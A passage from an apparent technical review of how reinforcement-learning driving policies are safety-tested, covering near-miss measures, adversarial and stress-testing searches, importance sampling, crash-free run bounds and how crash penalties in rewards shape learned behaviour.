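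The harder braking looks safer if only the gap in front is measured, since it leaves 16 metres. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating the Unseen* that one sudden deceleration in a tightly packed line of cars can set off a multi-vehicle collision. The PPO policy that Kothari and colleagues trained showed a related pattern, with fewer front collisions but more rear ones.

Testers should therefore apply the measures to the vehicle behind as well. Reactive traffic can hide this danger, and replayed traffic can exaggerate it.

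### Five near-accident scenarios from 2020

*Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving* (Cao, Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) presents an early set of tests built around near misses. It focuses on situations where a small change calls for a completely different action. For example, the ego vehicle can turn left in front of a slow oncoming car but has to wait if that car is slightly faster. A network that learns smooth responses tends to blur the boundary between turning and waiting.

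Each scenario involves the ego vehicle and one other car that behaves carelessly or aggressively:

- In Cross Traffic, a building hides a car approaching the same junction.
- In Halting Car, the car ahead occasionally stops abruptly.
- In Wrong Direction, an oncoming car cuts into the ego vehicle's lane.
- In Unprotected Turn, the ego vehicle turns left while a truck hides an oncoming car.
- In Merge, the ego vehicle tries to enter a gap, and the car behind the gap may accelerate to close it.

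Every scenario also has an easy setting, in which the other car is absent or cannot collide with the ego vehicle. The simulator chose between the easy and difficult settings with equal probability and shifted the cars' starting positions at random. The easy runs matter because a policy that always crawls loses time in them for no benefit.

The tested policy, H-ReIL, combined imitation and reinforcement learning. Cao and colleagues first trained two driving modes by imitation, one aggressive and one timid, using demonstrations from hand-coded drivers in four scenarios and from a human driver in Merge. They then used reinforcement learning (PPO) to train a switch that repeatedly chose which mode controlled the steering and braking. The switch received a small penalty at every step, to encourage speed, and a very large penalty for a collision.

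The researchers compared H-ReIL with each mode alone, with random switching and with plain imitation, a single policy trained on both kinds of demonstration. They used 100 test runs per scenario in CARLA and in CARLO, a simple two-dimensional simulator of their own. H-ReIL collided less often than the aggressive mode, random switching and plain imitation, and about as often as the timid mode. It finished sooner than both the timid mode and plain imitation. In a separate study, 49 people who rated recorded merges preferred H-ReIL's driving to that of the aggressive mode, the timid mode and plain imitation.

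These results support switching between modes, but they don't show that reinforcement learning handles near misses better than imitation. The comparison included neither a policy trained entirely by reinforcement learning nor a hand-written switching rule. Collision rates were reported only for the difficult setting, so each is probably based on about 50 runs. In CARLO's Halting Car and Wrong Direction scenarios, switching's advantage over plain imitation was mainly speed, and the number of accidents was similar. The scenarios were designed to produce near misses, but the study didn't count them, and its main results were collisions, completion times and rewards rather than TTC or distance.

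### More recent training and tests

In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train two policies on a simulated racetrack with 15 other cars. One policy overtook cars going the same way, and the other drove against the traffic. The researchers then tested each policy, without further training, in a one-tenth-scale physical car at an intersection, where another car approached on a collision course. The baseline was a conventional controller that recalculates its path by numerical optimisation.

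| Controller | Other car from the right | Head-on | Other car from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 7 of 10 avoided | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained on overtaking | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trained against the traffic | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The policies differ by only one run in the side-on tests, so those differences mean very little. The head-on result is more interesting, and it makes sense that practice with oncoming cars would help. Even so, the best policy crashed in four of ten head-on runs at only 1 metre per second.

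Training in tighter traffic does not necessarily teach a policy to leave more room. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) trained one starting policy on three different mixes of scenarios and tested the resulting policies in the same situation. The policy trained on the mix with the densest traffic and smallest margins accepted a narrow gap and crashed. The second policy avoided the conflict but then left the road after a large steering correction. The third slowed earlier and completed the scenario. The mixes differed in several ways, and the paper does not claim that any single factor caused the results. The margins were small only compared with those in the other mixes. The minimum time to collision (TTC) in the riskiest mix was 6.88 seconds, far above what most people would call a near miss.

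### Why a graded signal helps, and how it goes wrong

If the only safety signal in training is a penalty for crashing, missing a car by ten centimetres earns the same reward as missing it by three metres. The value function can eventually learn that the closer pass is dangerous, because some passes like it end in a crash, but this takes many attempts. A graded penalty gives a signal on every close pass, so the policy can improve without first crashing. For example, whenever time to collision (TTC) falls below 2 seconds, one could subtract 1 − TTC/2 from the reward. The penalty is then 0.1 at 1.8 seconds and 0.9 at 0.2 seconds.

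Jha and colleagues trained their emergency controller on a more general signal. Their safety threat indicator compares the places the car could safely reach in the next few seconds with and without other road users:

STI = (N_empty − N_traffic) / N_empty.

If the car could reach 40 spots on an empty road but only 10 in the actual traffic, the STI is 0.75. The reward rose as the STI fell and included a penalty for intervening, so that the controller would not brake all the time. In the simulated cut-ins, a higher STI went with a higher chance of a crash within the next three seconds. In Argoverse, a set of recordings from real roads, at least 90% of road users had an STI of zero, so even a graded measure gives no signal for most of ordinary driving.

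Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested near-miss rewards on a policy trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA. Their full reward gave continuous feedback on closeness to other road users, lane position, progress, comfort and uncertainty. When they replaced it with penalties for events alone, collisions rose from 0.006 to 0.009 per kilometre and training became less stable. This result only modestly supports near-miss rewards, because the two versions differed in much more than their treatment of near misses. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. In another test, giving progress more weight raised route completion by 2.1% but added 0.002 collisions per kilometre.

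Researchers can also reward the surrounding vehicles for creating close encounters. Yang, Li and Hu (2024) trained other vehicles this way in *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, while the tested policy learned alongside them. They designed the reward to vary by degree both before and after contact.

A policy can meet a threshold without becoming safer. If the score counts encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, a policy that used to have a few could learn to hold TTC at 1.6 seconds continuously, and its count would fall to zero. It could also drive faster at the same TTC, which, as the braking formula shows, leaves less braking capacity in reserve.

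Tailgating is the clearest example. If the ego vehicle follows 5 metres behind another car, both at 30 metres per second, it has no TTC and needs no braking, because the gap isn't closing. But if the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle does the same half a second later, they collide about two seconds after the first car began to brake. Time headway, the gap divided by the follower's speed, reveals the problem because it is only 0.17 seconds here.

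A graded penalty removes the abrupt cutoff at 1.5 seconds but still fails to penalise tailgating. It can also make a policy too cautious, since waiting is the easiest way to avoid every close encounter. A measure used as a training reward is therefore a poor final test of the same policy. Collisions, progress and a measure left out of the reward are a better check.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

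Near misses are worth counting partly because crashes are rare. SHRP2, a large American study that recorded people's everyday driving, captured hundreds of crashes and thousands of near crashes. Traffic researchers often draw this as a pyramid, with many minor conflicts at the bottom and a few crashes at the top. *How good are deep learning methods for automated road safety analysis* (2025) also uses this pyramid. If the proportions between layers stay roughly the same, counting the less serious events gives an early estimate of the number of crashes.

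*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Segments with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates, even after allowing for road type, ramps and number of lanes. One Californian freeway merge had more than 80 crashes in ten years and a hard-braking rate over 70 times the average for the state's freeways.

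The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the hard-braking rate was associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California, so a formula for converting braking rates to crash rates that worked in one state would be badly wrong in the other.

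The study also compared places rather than drivers. A badly designed merge causes both braking and crashes, whoever is driving. A policy that brakes less hard at that merge won't necessarily crash less, because it may be reacting too late.

The individual measures are also unreliable. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well several of them separate dangerous from safe sequences in recordings of human drivers. With the alarm set to catch between 90% and 100% of the dangerous sequences, a two-dimensional version of TTC gave false alarms in about 20% of safe sequences on average in data from the 100-Car study, another American recording project. On the SHRP2 crash data, the figure was 48%. A risk score learned from comparisons between dangerous and safer moments did better, with 3% and 14%, although it was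 trained only on the 100-Car data. Closeness is evidently related to crashes, but simple formulas based on it don't work reliably across datasets.

Li, Cao and colleagues also criticize existing measures. They point out that many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that researchers agree on what counts as dangerous only when the value is very low. They consider such measures reliable for ranking encounters by severity but not for calculating how many crashes to expect.

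Ratios from human driving may not apply to a learned driving policy. Westhofen and colleagues note that a suitable TTC limit can differ between human-driven and automated vehicles. In the braking example, where the initial TTC is 2 seconds, a person who takes one second to react must brake at 7.5 m/s², which is an emergency stop. A computer that reacts in a tenth of a second needs less than 4 m/s², which is fairly routine. A policy can also fail without any earlier near misses, for example when one that brakes well for cars first encounters a wall and doesn't react to it.

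Despite their doubts about the measures, Li, Cao and colleagues argue that safety research must learn from near misses. Crashes are so rare and so dependent on chance that estimates based on them alone remain unstable. Many drives that ended safely contained late reactions or short gaps, and a small change would have turned some of them into crashes. The researchers propose recreating these moments in simulation, varying the conditions, and adding the cases with a high estimated crash probability to the training data.

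In the braking example, a car with maximum braking of 8 m/s² stops in time if it reacts within about 1.06 seconds. If 3% of reactions take longer, the encounter represents 0.03 expected crashes, even though the recorded drive ended safely. Another encounter with the same TTC might represent 0.3 expected crashes or almost none, a difference that a plain count would not show.

The 3% figure is the weak point because it has to come from a model of how drivers, policies and road surfaces behave. Li, Cao and colleagues warn that simulators under-represent dangerous combinations, such as a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking together. They set out a research agenda and do not demonstrate that the method predicts real crash rates. For now, near misses are more useful for choosing which encounters to replay and vary than as a substitute for a crash rate.

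## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Hand-written scenarios cover only the hazards their authors thought of. To look for others, a failure search automatically varies the traffic, weather or road until the policy under test crashes or breaks a rule. This produces examples of failures but doesn't measure how common they are. Because the search selects for crashes, the crash rate in its runs can be far higher than in ordinary driving.

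Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, write the frequency of crashes as a sum over all scenarios X:

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | X) × P(X).

P(X), the exposure, is how often scenario X occurs in the driving the policy is intended for. P(crash | X) is the policy's chance of crashing when X occurs. Suppose a policy always crashes when a lorry sheds its load just ahead, which happens on one trip in a million. It also crashes in 1% of sharp cut-ins, which happen on one trip in 100. A search would probably find the lorry scenario first, since it causes a crash every time, but the cut-ins cause 100 times as many crashes.

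### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing takes some account of exposure by looking for the most probable way for a system to fail. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes the framework and applies it to a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. For a car, a typical version works as follows:

1. The simulator resets to a chosen starting state, such as a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing.
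2. At each step, the search program picks a disturbance, such as the pedestrian slowing down or an error in a sensor reading. A model of normal behaviour gives the probability of that disturbance.
3. The simulator moves everything forward by one step, with the tested policy driving as usual. The search program receives the logarithm of the probability as its reward.
4. The episode ends at a crash or a time limit. If there was no crash, the search program receives a large penalty.
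5. Over many episodes, reinforcement learning adjusts the program's choices to increase its total reward.

The reward uses a logarithm because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms. The crash with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable one.

Suppose that at each of three steps a pedestrian keeps pace with probability 0.79, slows down with probability 0.20 or darts forward with probability 0.01. The car hits the pedestrian in two cases. In the first, the pedestrian keeps pace twice and then darts forward, which has a probability of 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.01 = 0.006 and a total reward of −5.1. In the second, the pedestrian slows down twice and then keeps pace, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.79 = 0.032 and a total reward of −3.5. The search should choose the second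 case, which is five times as likely and easier for a human test designer to overlook.

The crash rate from this starting state is the sum of the two probabilities, about 0.038, but the search returns only the larger one. In a realistic simulation with hundreds of steps, any single sequence is extremely improbable, and the most probable crash may account for only a small fraction of crashes.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. It found that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, was more efficient than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) pointed out that their earlier solver needed access to the system's internal state and a new search for every starting state, even though similar states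 tend to have similar failures. They demonstrated an improved solver on a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

Lee also describes a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. Engineers could use it to check whether retraining a policy has introduced a fault.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. Both tendencies make sense given the reward. A pedestrian who steps out five metres in front of a fast car produces a crash whatever the policy does, and once the search has found one rewarding crash, it gains little by finding a different kind. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search and found a larger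 and more varied set of failures.

### A vehicle trained to cause crashes

Another approach is to train a second road user, called an adversarial agent, to make the policy crash. Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella did this in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, using two cars on a two-lane road in highway-env. They trained the ego vehicle by reinforcement learning with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each available action so that the vehicle can take the one with the highest value. The car in front followed IDM rules during this training. They trained ten policies and kept the one that crashed least often behind an IDM car, which had a crash rate that rounded to zero.

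The researchers made the adversary by copying the trained policy into the front car and training the copy further while keeping the ego policy fixed. The copy still earned reward for driving fast and keeping right, but it was no longer penalized for collisions. It was penalized for pulling away from the ego vehicle and, less heavily, for changing lanes. Otherwise it earned 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the cars. It also received a bonus if the two cars collided.

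The researchers kept the reward for good driving to discourage crashes that the ego vehicle could not avoid. They also ended the episode as soon as the ego vehicle overtook, so the adversary could not learn to hit it from behind.

Ten adversaries trained in this way caused crashes in 95% of test episodes on average. In one typical crash, both cars changed lanes at the same time. In another, the adversary moved into the ego vehicle's lane and the ego vehicle slowed too late.

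For comparison, the researchers tested a front car that chose its actions at random, and it caused crashes in 39% of episodes. The ego policy had apparently learned to drive behind only one predictable kind of car, so even random actions could cause a crash. The adversary's contribution is therefore better measured by the rise from 39% to 95% than by the rise from almost zero.

### SafeBench

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) combined several search methods in one CARLA benchmark. It started from eight situations that commonly precede crashes, based on a list from the American road safety agency NHTSA. These include an obstacle straight ahead, a lane change and another driver running a red light. Each situation has ten routes.

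Four methods then generated dangerous versions of the situations. The first used reinforcement learning to choose a cyclist's starting position, and the researchers adapted it to all eight situations. The second altered the paths of surrounding vehicles. The third tried combinations of settings on a grid, and the fourth searched for dangerous paths under constraints meant to keep them realistic.

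The methods produced 3,140 scenarios. Xu and colleagues ran them all with four driving policies and kept the 2,352 in which at least two policies crashed. The policies were trained by reinforcement learning on random ordinary scenarios, using the standard algorithms PPO, SAC, TD3 and DDPG. The results below are for policies with the simplest input. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and combines ten measures of safety, progress and driving style.

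| Policy | Score in ordinary scenarios | Score in selected scenarios | Collision rate in selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 83% |
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78% |

The collision rates average 75%, largely because of how the scenarios were selected. If at least two of the four policies crash in every scenario, the average must be at least 50%, apart from variation between runs. The rates are useful for comparing the policies on hard cases, but not for estimating how often they crash in general.

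The policies also received only four numbers as input: the distance to the next point on the route, the forward speed, the turning speed and a signal for a vehicle in front. None of these describes a car approaching from the side, so some of the crashes may be due more to missing information than to poor decisions.

There is only thin evidence for the trade-off that Xu and colleagues see between ordinary and dangerous scenarios. They infer it from SAC, which scored best in the former and worst in the latter. But PPO scored only 0.014 points below SAC in ordinary driving and did much better in the selected dangerous scenarios, while DDPG did badly in both. The table does show that three policies with nearly equal scores in ordinary traffic can differ considerably in dangerous situations.

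### Reinforcement learning compared with a simpler search

A search by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing, so to be worthwhile it needs to find more failures than a method that takes less. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. Falsification is another name for failure search. The tested cars followed hand-written rules for keeping their distance and changing lane, so the results are about the search method, not learned drivers.

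The adversary drove in front of the other cars. It succeeded if two of those cars came closer together than a set safety distance while it kept its own safety distance. Chang and colleagues compared cross-entropy search with an adversary trained using SAC, a reinforcement learning method. Cross-entropy search draws the settings of a manoeuvre at random, keeps the most successful draws and makes similar ones more likely in the next round.

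| Scenario | Search method | Failures per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane line of cars | cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single-lane line of cars | SAC | 104 | 7.3 |
| Multi-lane highway | cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Multi-lane highway | SAC | 155 | 7.2 |

On the single lane, cross-entropy search found five times as many failures as SAC. SAC did better on the highway, where the adversary can also steer, but each of its runs took more than three times as long, so it found roughly 80 failures per hour of simulation, compared with roughly 190 for cross-entropy search.

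The variety of failures matters as well as their number, since ten different crashes are more useful than a hundred versions of one. On the highway, each method did better on one of the two measures of variety. SAC's failures there scored higher for severity, based on braking, speed and distance at the time. The differences in measured realism were smaller than the variation between repeated experiments, although Chang and colleagues conclude that SAC found more realistic failures. The simpler search looks like the better first choice for a manoeuvre that a few settings can describe.

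### Dense fog and a reversing car

In *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020), the search program controlled the time of day, rain, fog, wetness, and the position and speed of one other car. It tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Apollo uses neural networks to detect objects and has separate planning and control modules, so it is not a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

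The search program earned 100 points for a collision and otherwise the inverse of the time to collision, calculated from the distance between the two cars and the difference in their speeds. It found that with the fog at maximum, Apollo could no longer read a traffic light and stopped driving, but no collision occurred. The formula may have encouraged this result, because the program earns points when the other car moves near a stationary Apollo, even if that car isn't heading towards Apollo.

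Cho and Behl call stopping logically correct, but add that a sudden stop could lead to a collision with other moving vehicles. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the situation is plausible, a competent driver could have avoided the bad outcome, and the policy was at fault.

Dense fog is plausible, but it would not appear suddenly. The car had no crash to avoid, and refusing to pass a traffic light it could not read is hardly a fault. The test would be more informative if the fog thickened gradually and the car were scored on whether it slowed early and stopped somewhere safe.

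In a second experiment, the search program controlled only the other car's speed along a fixed path, but it could choose negative speeds. The other car moved out of Apollo's way, and Apollo marked it as something to ignore. When Apollo was right behind it, the car reversed and hit Apollo. Drivers do reverse without looking, so this could happen, though the timing looks contrived. The other driver is mostly to blame. Whether Apollo could have avoided the crash depends on how quickly the car reversed and from how far away.

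Researchers can build these criteria into the search. In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to edit traffic scenes by adding vehicles, changing their paths or closing off part of the road, as a parked car or construction site would. A model trained on real driving data keeps the scenes plausible by penalising unlikely edits.

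Liu and colleagues measure how dangerous a scene is by counting how many of a fixed set of manoeuvres, such as going straight or changing lane, are safe. The fewer there are, the more dangerous the scene. If none is safe, the program receives a penalty, because a scene with no way out can't be used to tell a good driver from a bad one. The check depends on the set of manoeuvres. A scene may have a way out that isn't in the set, or one that exists only for a driver who reacts instantly.

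Fault is the hardest criterion to apply. Chang and colleagues required the adversary to keep its own safety distance, but a car can do that and still endanger others by braking sharply in front of them. Discarding every crash that another vehicle caused would be too strict, since Doreste and colleagues cite studies in which other vehicles' manoeuvres caused more than 80% of accidents involving automated cars in California. It makes sense to keep the avoidable crashes and record fault separately.

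### Does retraining against one adversary protect against others?

Once a search has found crashes, engineers can train the policy on them. Doreste and colleagues resumed training their ego policy with the most effective adversary in front of it. The policy's crash rate against that adversary fell to zero in all ten training runs.

This result shows that the original crashes were avoidable. That was not obvious because, according to the paper, the cars started only 0.5 to 2 metres apart, at speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second.

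The retrained policy avoided crashes by slowing to the minimum speed of 20 metres per second and staying there. The front car had the same minimum, so a car driving at 20 could not catch up with it. On a real road, the car in front can brake to a standstill, so holding that speed would not rule out a collision. The researchers suggest a smaller collision penalty if such cautious driving is too slow. They tested the retrained policy only against the adversary it had trained with.

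In *CRASH*, Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024) tested retrained policies against several adversaries. They used two cars in highway-env and trained both the ego vehicle and the adversary with DQN. The adversary caused crashes in 90% of episodes against the learned policy and 97% against a rule-based driver. Some of these crashes may have been entirely the adversary's fault, since the researchers counted every collision. An adversary that started behind the ego vehicle quickly learned to speed up and rear-end it.

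The researchers then alternated between training a new adversary and retraining the ego policy, for five rounds. They compared three ways of choosing opponents: only the newest one, a random choice from all earlier ones, and a choice weighted towards the strongest. The table gives crash rates against the five adversaries that each method produced.

| Opponents in training | Original policy, average | Final policy against newest adversary | Final policy against four earlier adversaries | Final policy, average |
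|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 60% | 20% | 58–62% | 52% |
| Random choice | 64% | 39% | 28–50% | 38% |
| Strongest favoured | 56% | 26% | 52–92% | 58% |

The policy that trained only against the newest adversary had largely lost the ability to handle the others. Its 20% crash rate against the newest would have looked like a success if the researchers had tested only that adversary. Choosing opponents at random worked best and reduced the average crash rate from 64% to 38%. *CRASH* reports this as a 26% reduction, but it is a drop of 26 percentage points, or about 40% in relative terms.

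By the end, the policy trained against randomly chosen opponents had practised against all five adversaries, so its average of 38% doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The earlier rounds give some idea, because each retrained policy then faced an adversary it had never met. Policies trained only against the newest opponent crashed in 67% to 87% of these encounters, compared with 34% to 58% for those trained against randomly chosen opponents. Part of this difference may come from the adversaries. In the second case, they had trained against many versions of the ego policy, so they may have been less specialised in beating the latest one.

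Training against varied opponents therefore seems to give partial protection. Each rate comes from only 100 episodes, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Even the best final policy crashed in more than a third of episodes on a road with only one other car.

### What a run without failures shows

Estimating a frequency requires runs drawn at random from the driving that matters. If a policy completes 200 such runs without a crash, its crash probability could still be well above zero. If the true probability is p, the chance of 200 clean runs is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

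(1 − p)^200 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015.

The test is therefore compatible with a crash rate of up to about 1.5%, or one crash in 67 runs. Dividing 3 by the number of crash-free runs gives a good approximation of this upper bound. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crash-free runs, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If a tester runs 20 scenarios ten times each and the simulator repeats them exactly, only 20 of the runs count as independent, and the bound rises to about 14%. The calculation also assumes that nobody used the runs to improve the policy. If engineers fix each crash and repeat the same 200 scenarios until all are clean, the final result shows that the policy fits those scenarios and gives no bound for new ones.

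A bound also applies only to the kind of driving sampled. Two hundred clean runs at closed lanes, for example, provide no information about cut-ins.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to test a rare hazard often and still estimate its natural frequency. The tester makes the hazard more common than it really is, then gives each run a weight to correct for this:

weight = natural probability of the run / its probability in the test.

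The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the runs that crashed, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a hazard occurs naturally in 1 run in 10,000, and the tester includes it in 1 run in 10. Each run with the hazard then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 40 of 10,000 test runs end in a crash, all of them in the hazard, the estimate is

40 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 0.000004,

or 4 crashes per million runs. The same figure follows from the exposure formula. About 1,000 runs contained the hazard and 40 of them crashed, which is 4%, and 4% of 1 in 10,000 is 4 in a million.

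Seeing 40 crashes of this kind without importance sampling would take about 10 million runs, so the method is 1,000 times faster here. Chance variation in the 40 crashes gives a 95% range for the crash rate of roughly 3 to 5 per million runs.

But that range covers only crashes in the chosen hazard. The other 9,000 or so runs had no crashes, so by the earlier formula the crash rate in ordinary driving could be as high as about 1 in 3,000. That is more than 80 times the estimate, so the test gives very little assurance about everything outside the chosen hazard, even though its figure for that hazard is precise.

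A single crash in an ordinary run would raise the estimate from 4 to about 115 per million. Ordinary runs are slightly under-represented in the test, so each has a weight of about 1.1, and one crash among them would add 1.1/10,000 to the estimate. If a test concentrates on the wrong hazards, its estimate will usually be too low and will look precise until such a crash occurs. Xu and colleagues cite research in which importance sampling and related methods consistently underestimated the risk of complex systems.

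The estimate will also be wrong if the tester assumes the wrong natural probability for the hazard. If the tester assumes 1 run in 10,000 but the hazard occurs in 1 in 2,000, the true failure rate is five times the estimate, and adding more runs won't correct the error.

In a scenario with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If a tester doubles the probability of an aggressive action at ten successive steps and the other driver takes it each time, the weight is 1/2^10, or about 1/1,000. Over long episodes, some weights become tiny and others very large, so a few runs can dominate the estimate.

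Some failure searches can't be corrected in this way. Sun and colleagues trained surrounding vehicles to cause crashes, and these vehicles always choose the action with the highest estimated value. Every other action a real driver might take then has zero probability in the test, and no weight can make up for runs that never happen. The researchers intended their method for finding weaknesses, so they grouped the resulting crashes by similarity and picked out typical and unusual ones for engineers to study.

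### Learning where to sample

Importance sampling works best when the tester knows where the policy is likely to fail, but a well-trained policy may fail too rarely to reveal this. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposes using related but less robust policies, which fail more often. The method learns to recognise the situations in which those policies fail, then concentrates the tests of the final policy on similar situations. It can reuse data collected during training, which already include some of the necessary crashes. The estimate of the failure probability remains unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated tests.

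The paper tested its method on simulated driving and humanoid control. It reports finding failures and estimating their rates "multiple orders of magnitude faster" than with random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. Random testing, the standard way to evaluate policies trained by reinforcement learning, could miss the failures entirely.

The gain depends on the final policy failing in the same kinds of situations as the weaker ones. If training removes the early faults and introduces a new one, the tests will concentrate on the wrong situations. The estimate is still correct on average, but any one test may easily miss the new fault.

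Feng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to surrounding traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). According to Doreste and colleagues, most vehicles in the test environment, NADE, behave according to probabilities taken from human driving, but occasionally one switches to an adversarial mode intended to cause a crash. The learning program receives a reward only when a crash occurs.

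This design suits frequency estimates better than a permanently hostile vehicle does. While a vehicle drives normally, its actions are as probable in the test as in natural traffic, so the ratio is 1 and only the few adversarial moments affect the weight. Testing is faster because those moments are made more common, as in the rare-hazard example.

Kulkarni and colleagues object that relying on recorded driving limits the test to manoeuvres in the data. A frequency estimate, however, needs some recorded data to supply the natural probabilities. Doreste and colleagues criticise controlling all the traffic with one central program, because real drivers decide independently and central control may produce unrealistic behaviour.

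### From crashes per scene to driving time

Some policies now crash very rarely in ordinary simulated traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained with PPO through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy control all the moving vehicles and learn together. The street scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. The policy receives the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the test excludes perception errors.

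In 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on, 99.8% of vehicles reached their goal. On average, 0.44% of the vehicles in a scene collided and 0.31% left the road or touched its edge, a total of 0.75%. Each scene lasts only 9 seconds, so the time between incidents for one vehicle is about

9 seconds / 0.0075 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

The time between collisions alone is 34 minutes, close to the researchers' own estimate of one crash about every half hour. They also estimate about 10 kilometres between crashes.

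Even 20 minutes may be too high an estimate, because many vehicles in the recordings start right next to their goal and hardly need to move. For vehicles that had to travel more than 2 metres, the rates in the training scenes were 0.5% for collisions and 0.6% for leaving the road, or about one incident every 14 minutes.

For comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in a study of San Francisco. The comparison is rough. The simulator counts every touch, including those the police would not record, but its scenes contained no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights.

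The researchers built the policy mainly to serve as traffic in tests of other systems. They report that the best comparable models trained on recorded driving collide in about 4% of cases. When simulated traffic crashes that often, engineers searching for failures have to work out whether each crash was caused by a fault in the tested policy or in the cars around it.

A policy can also do well on average but fail often in situations that were rare in its training data. Fewer than 2% of the vehicles in the training data had a goal located behind them. In 13 scenes that the researchers designed with such goals, only 53.5% of vehicles reached them. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes raised the figure to 100%, but, as with the retrained highway policy, the policy was tested on the same cases it had trained on.

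GIGAFLOW, a larger self-play system also presented in 2025, crashes far less often. Cornelisse and colleagues put its distance between crashes at 100,000 to 1 million kilometres. That figure comes from simulated traffic controlled by the same learned policy, and a human driver or a trained adversary may behave in ways that this policy never does. The highway policy that Doreste and colleagues tested almost never crashed behind the kind of car it had trained with, but it crashed in 39% of episodes behind one that drove at random.

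## What a crash costs the policy: rewards and the end of the episode

Reinforcement learning teaches a policy to avoid crashes only to the extent that crashing lowers its return. The reward may include a crash penalty, and if the crash ends the episode, the policy also loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. This lost reward is often much larger than the penalty. But if the later rewards would have added up to a negative total, crashing may increase the policy's return.

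Suppose a barricade closes the road and will open after 50 steps. Every step of waiting costs 1 point, to discourage dawdling, and the policy earns 20 points for reaching its destination just past the barricade. A crash costs 10 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, the two options compare as follows:

waiting: 50 × (−1) + 20 = −30

crashing at once: −10

The policy gets a higher return by driving into the barricade. A crash carries a 10-point penalty and ends the episode, whereas waiting returns −30. Waiting would be the better choice only if the penalty were above 30. With the 10-point penalty, the policy should also learn to wait if the barricades in training open after 20 steps (a return of 0), but to crash if they open after 40 (a return of −20).

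A positive reward for speed reverses the incentive. Suppose each step now earns up to 1 point for speed and nothing at a standstill, arriving earns no bonus, and 100 steps of open road follow the barricade. Waiting and then driving at full speed returns 100 points. Crashing immediately still returns −10, which is 110 points less. Waiting would return more even without a crash penalty.

If every episode had the same length, adding a positive constant to each step's reward would not change which policy is best. But when crashes end episodes early, a policy that crashes loses more reward, because it misses the constant on every remaining step. The default rescaling in highway-env has this effect, raising the reward for a slow second without a crash from 0 to 0.67.

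If a collision doesn't end the episode, the policy can still earn future reward, so only the explicit penalty discourages crashing. Feng, Li and colleagues (2022) trained policies this way with PPO in *TrafficGen*. The policy earned reward for forward movement and speed, plus 10 points for arriving or minus 5 for crashing or breaking a traffic rule. But the arrival bonus and the penalty applied only on the final step, and hitting a vehicle or the kerbside did not end the episode. As described, a policy could therefore hit a car halfway along the route and lose only time.

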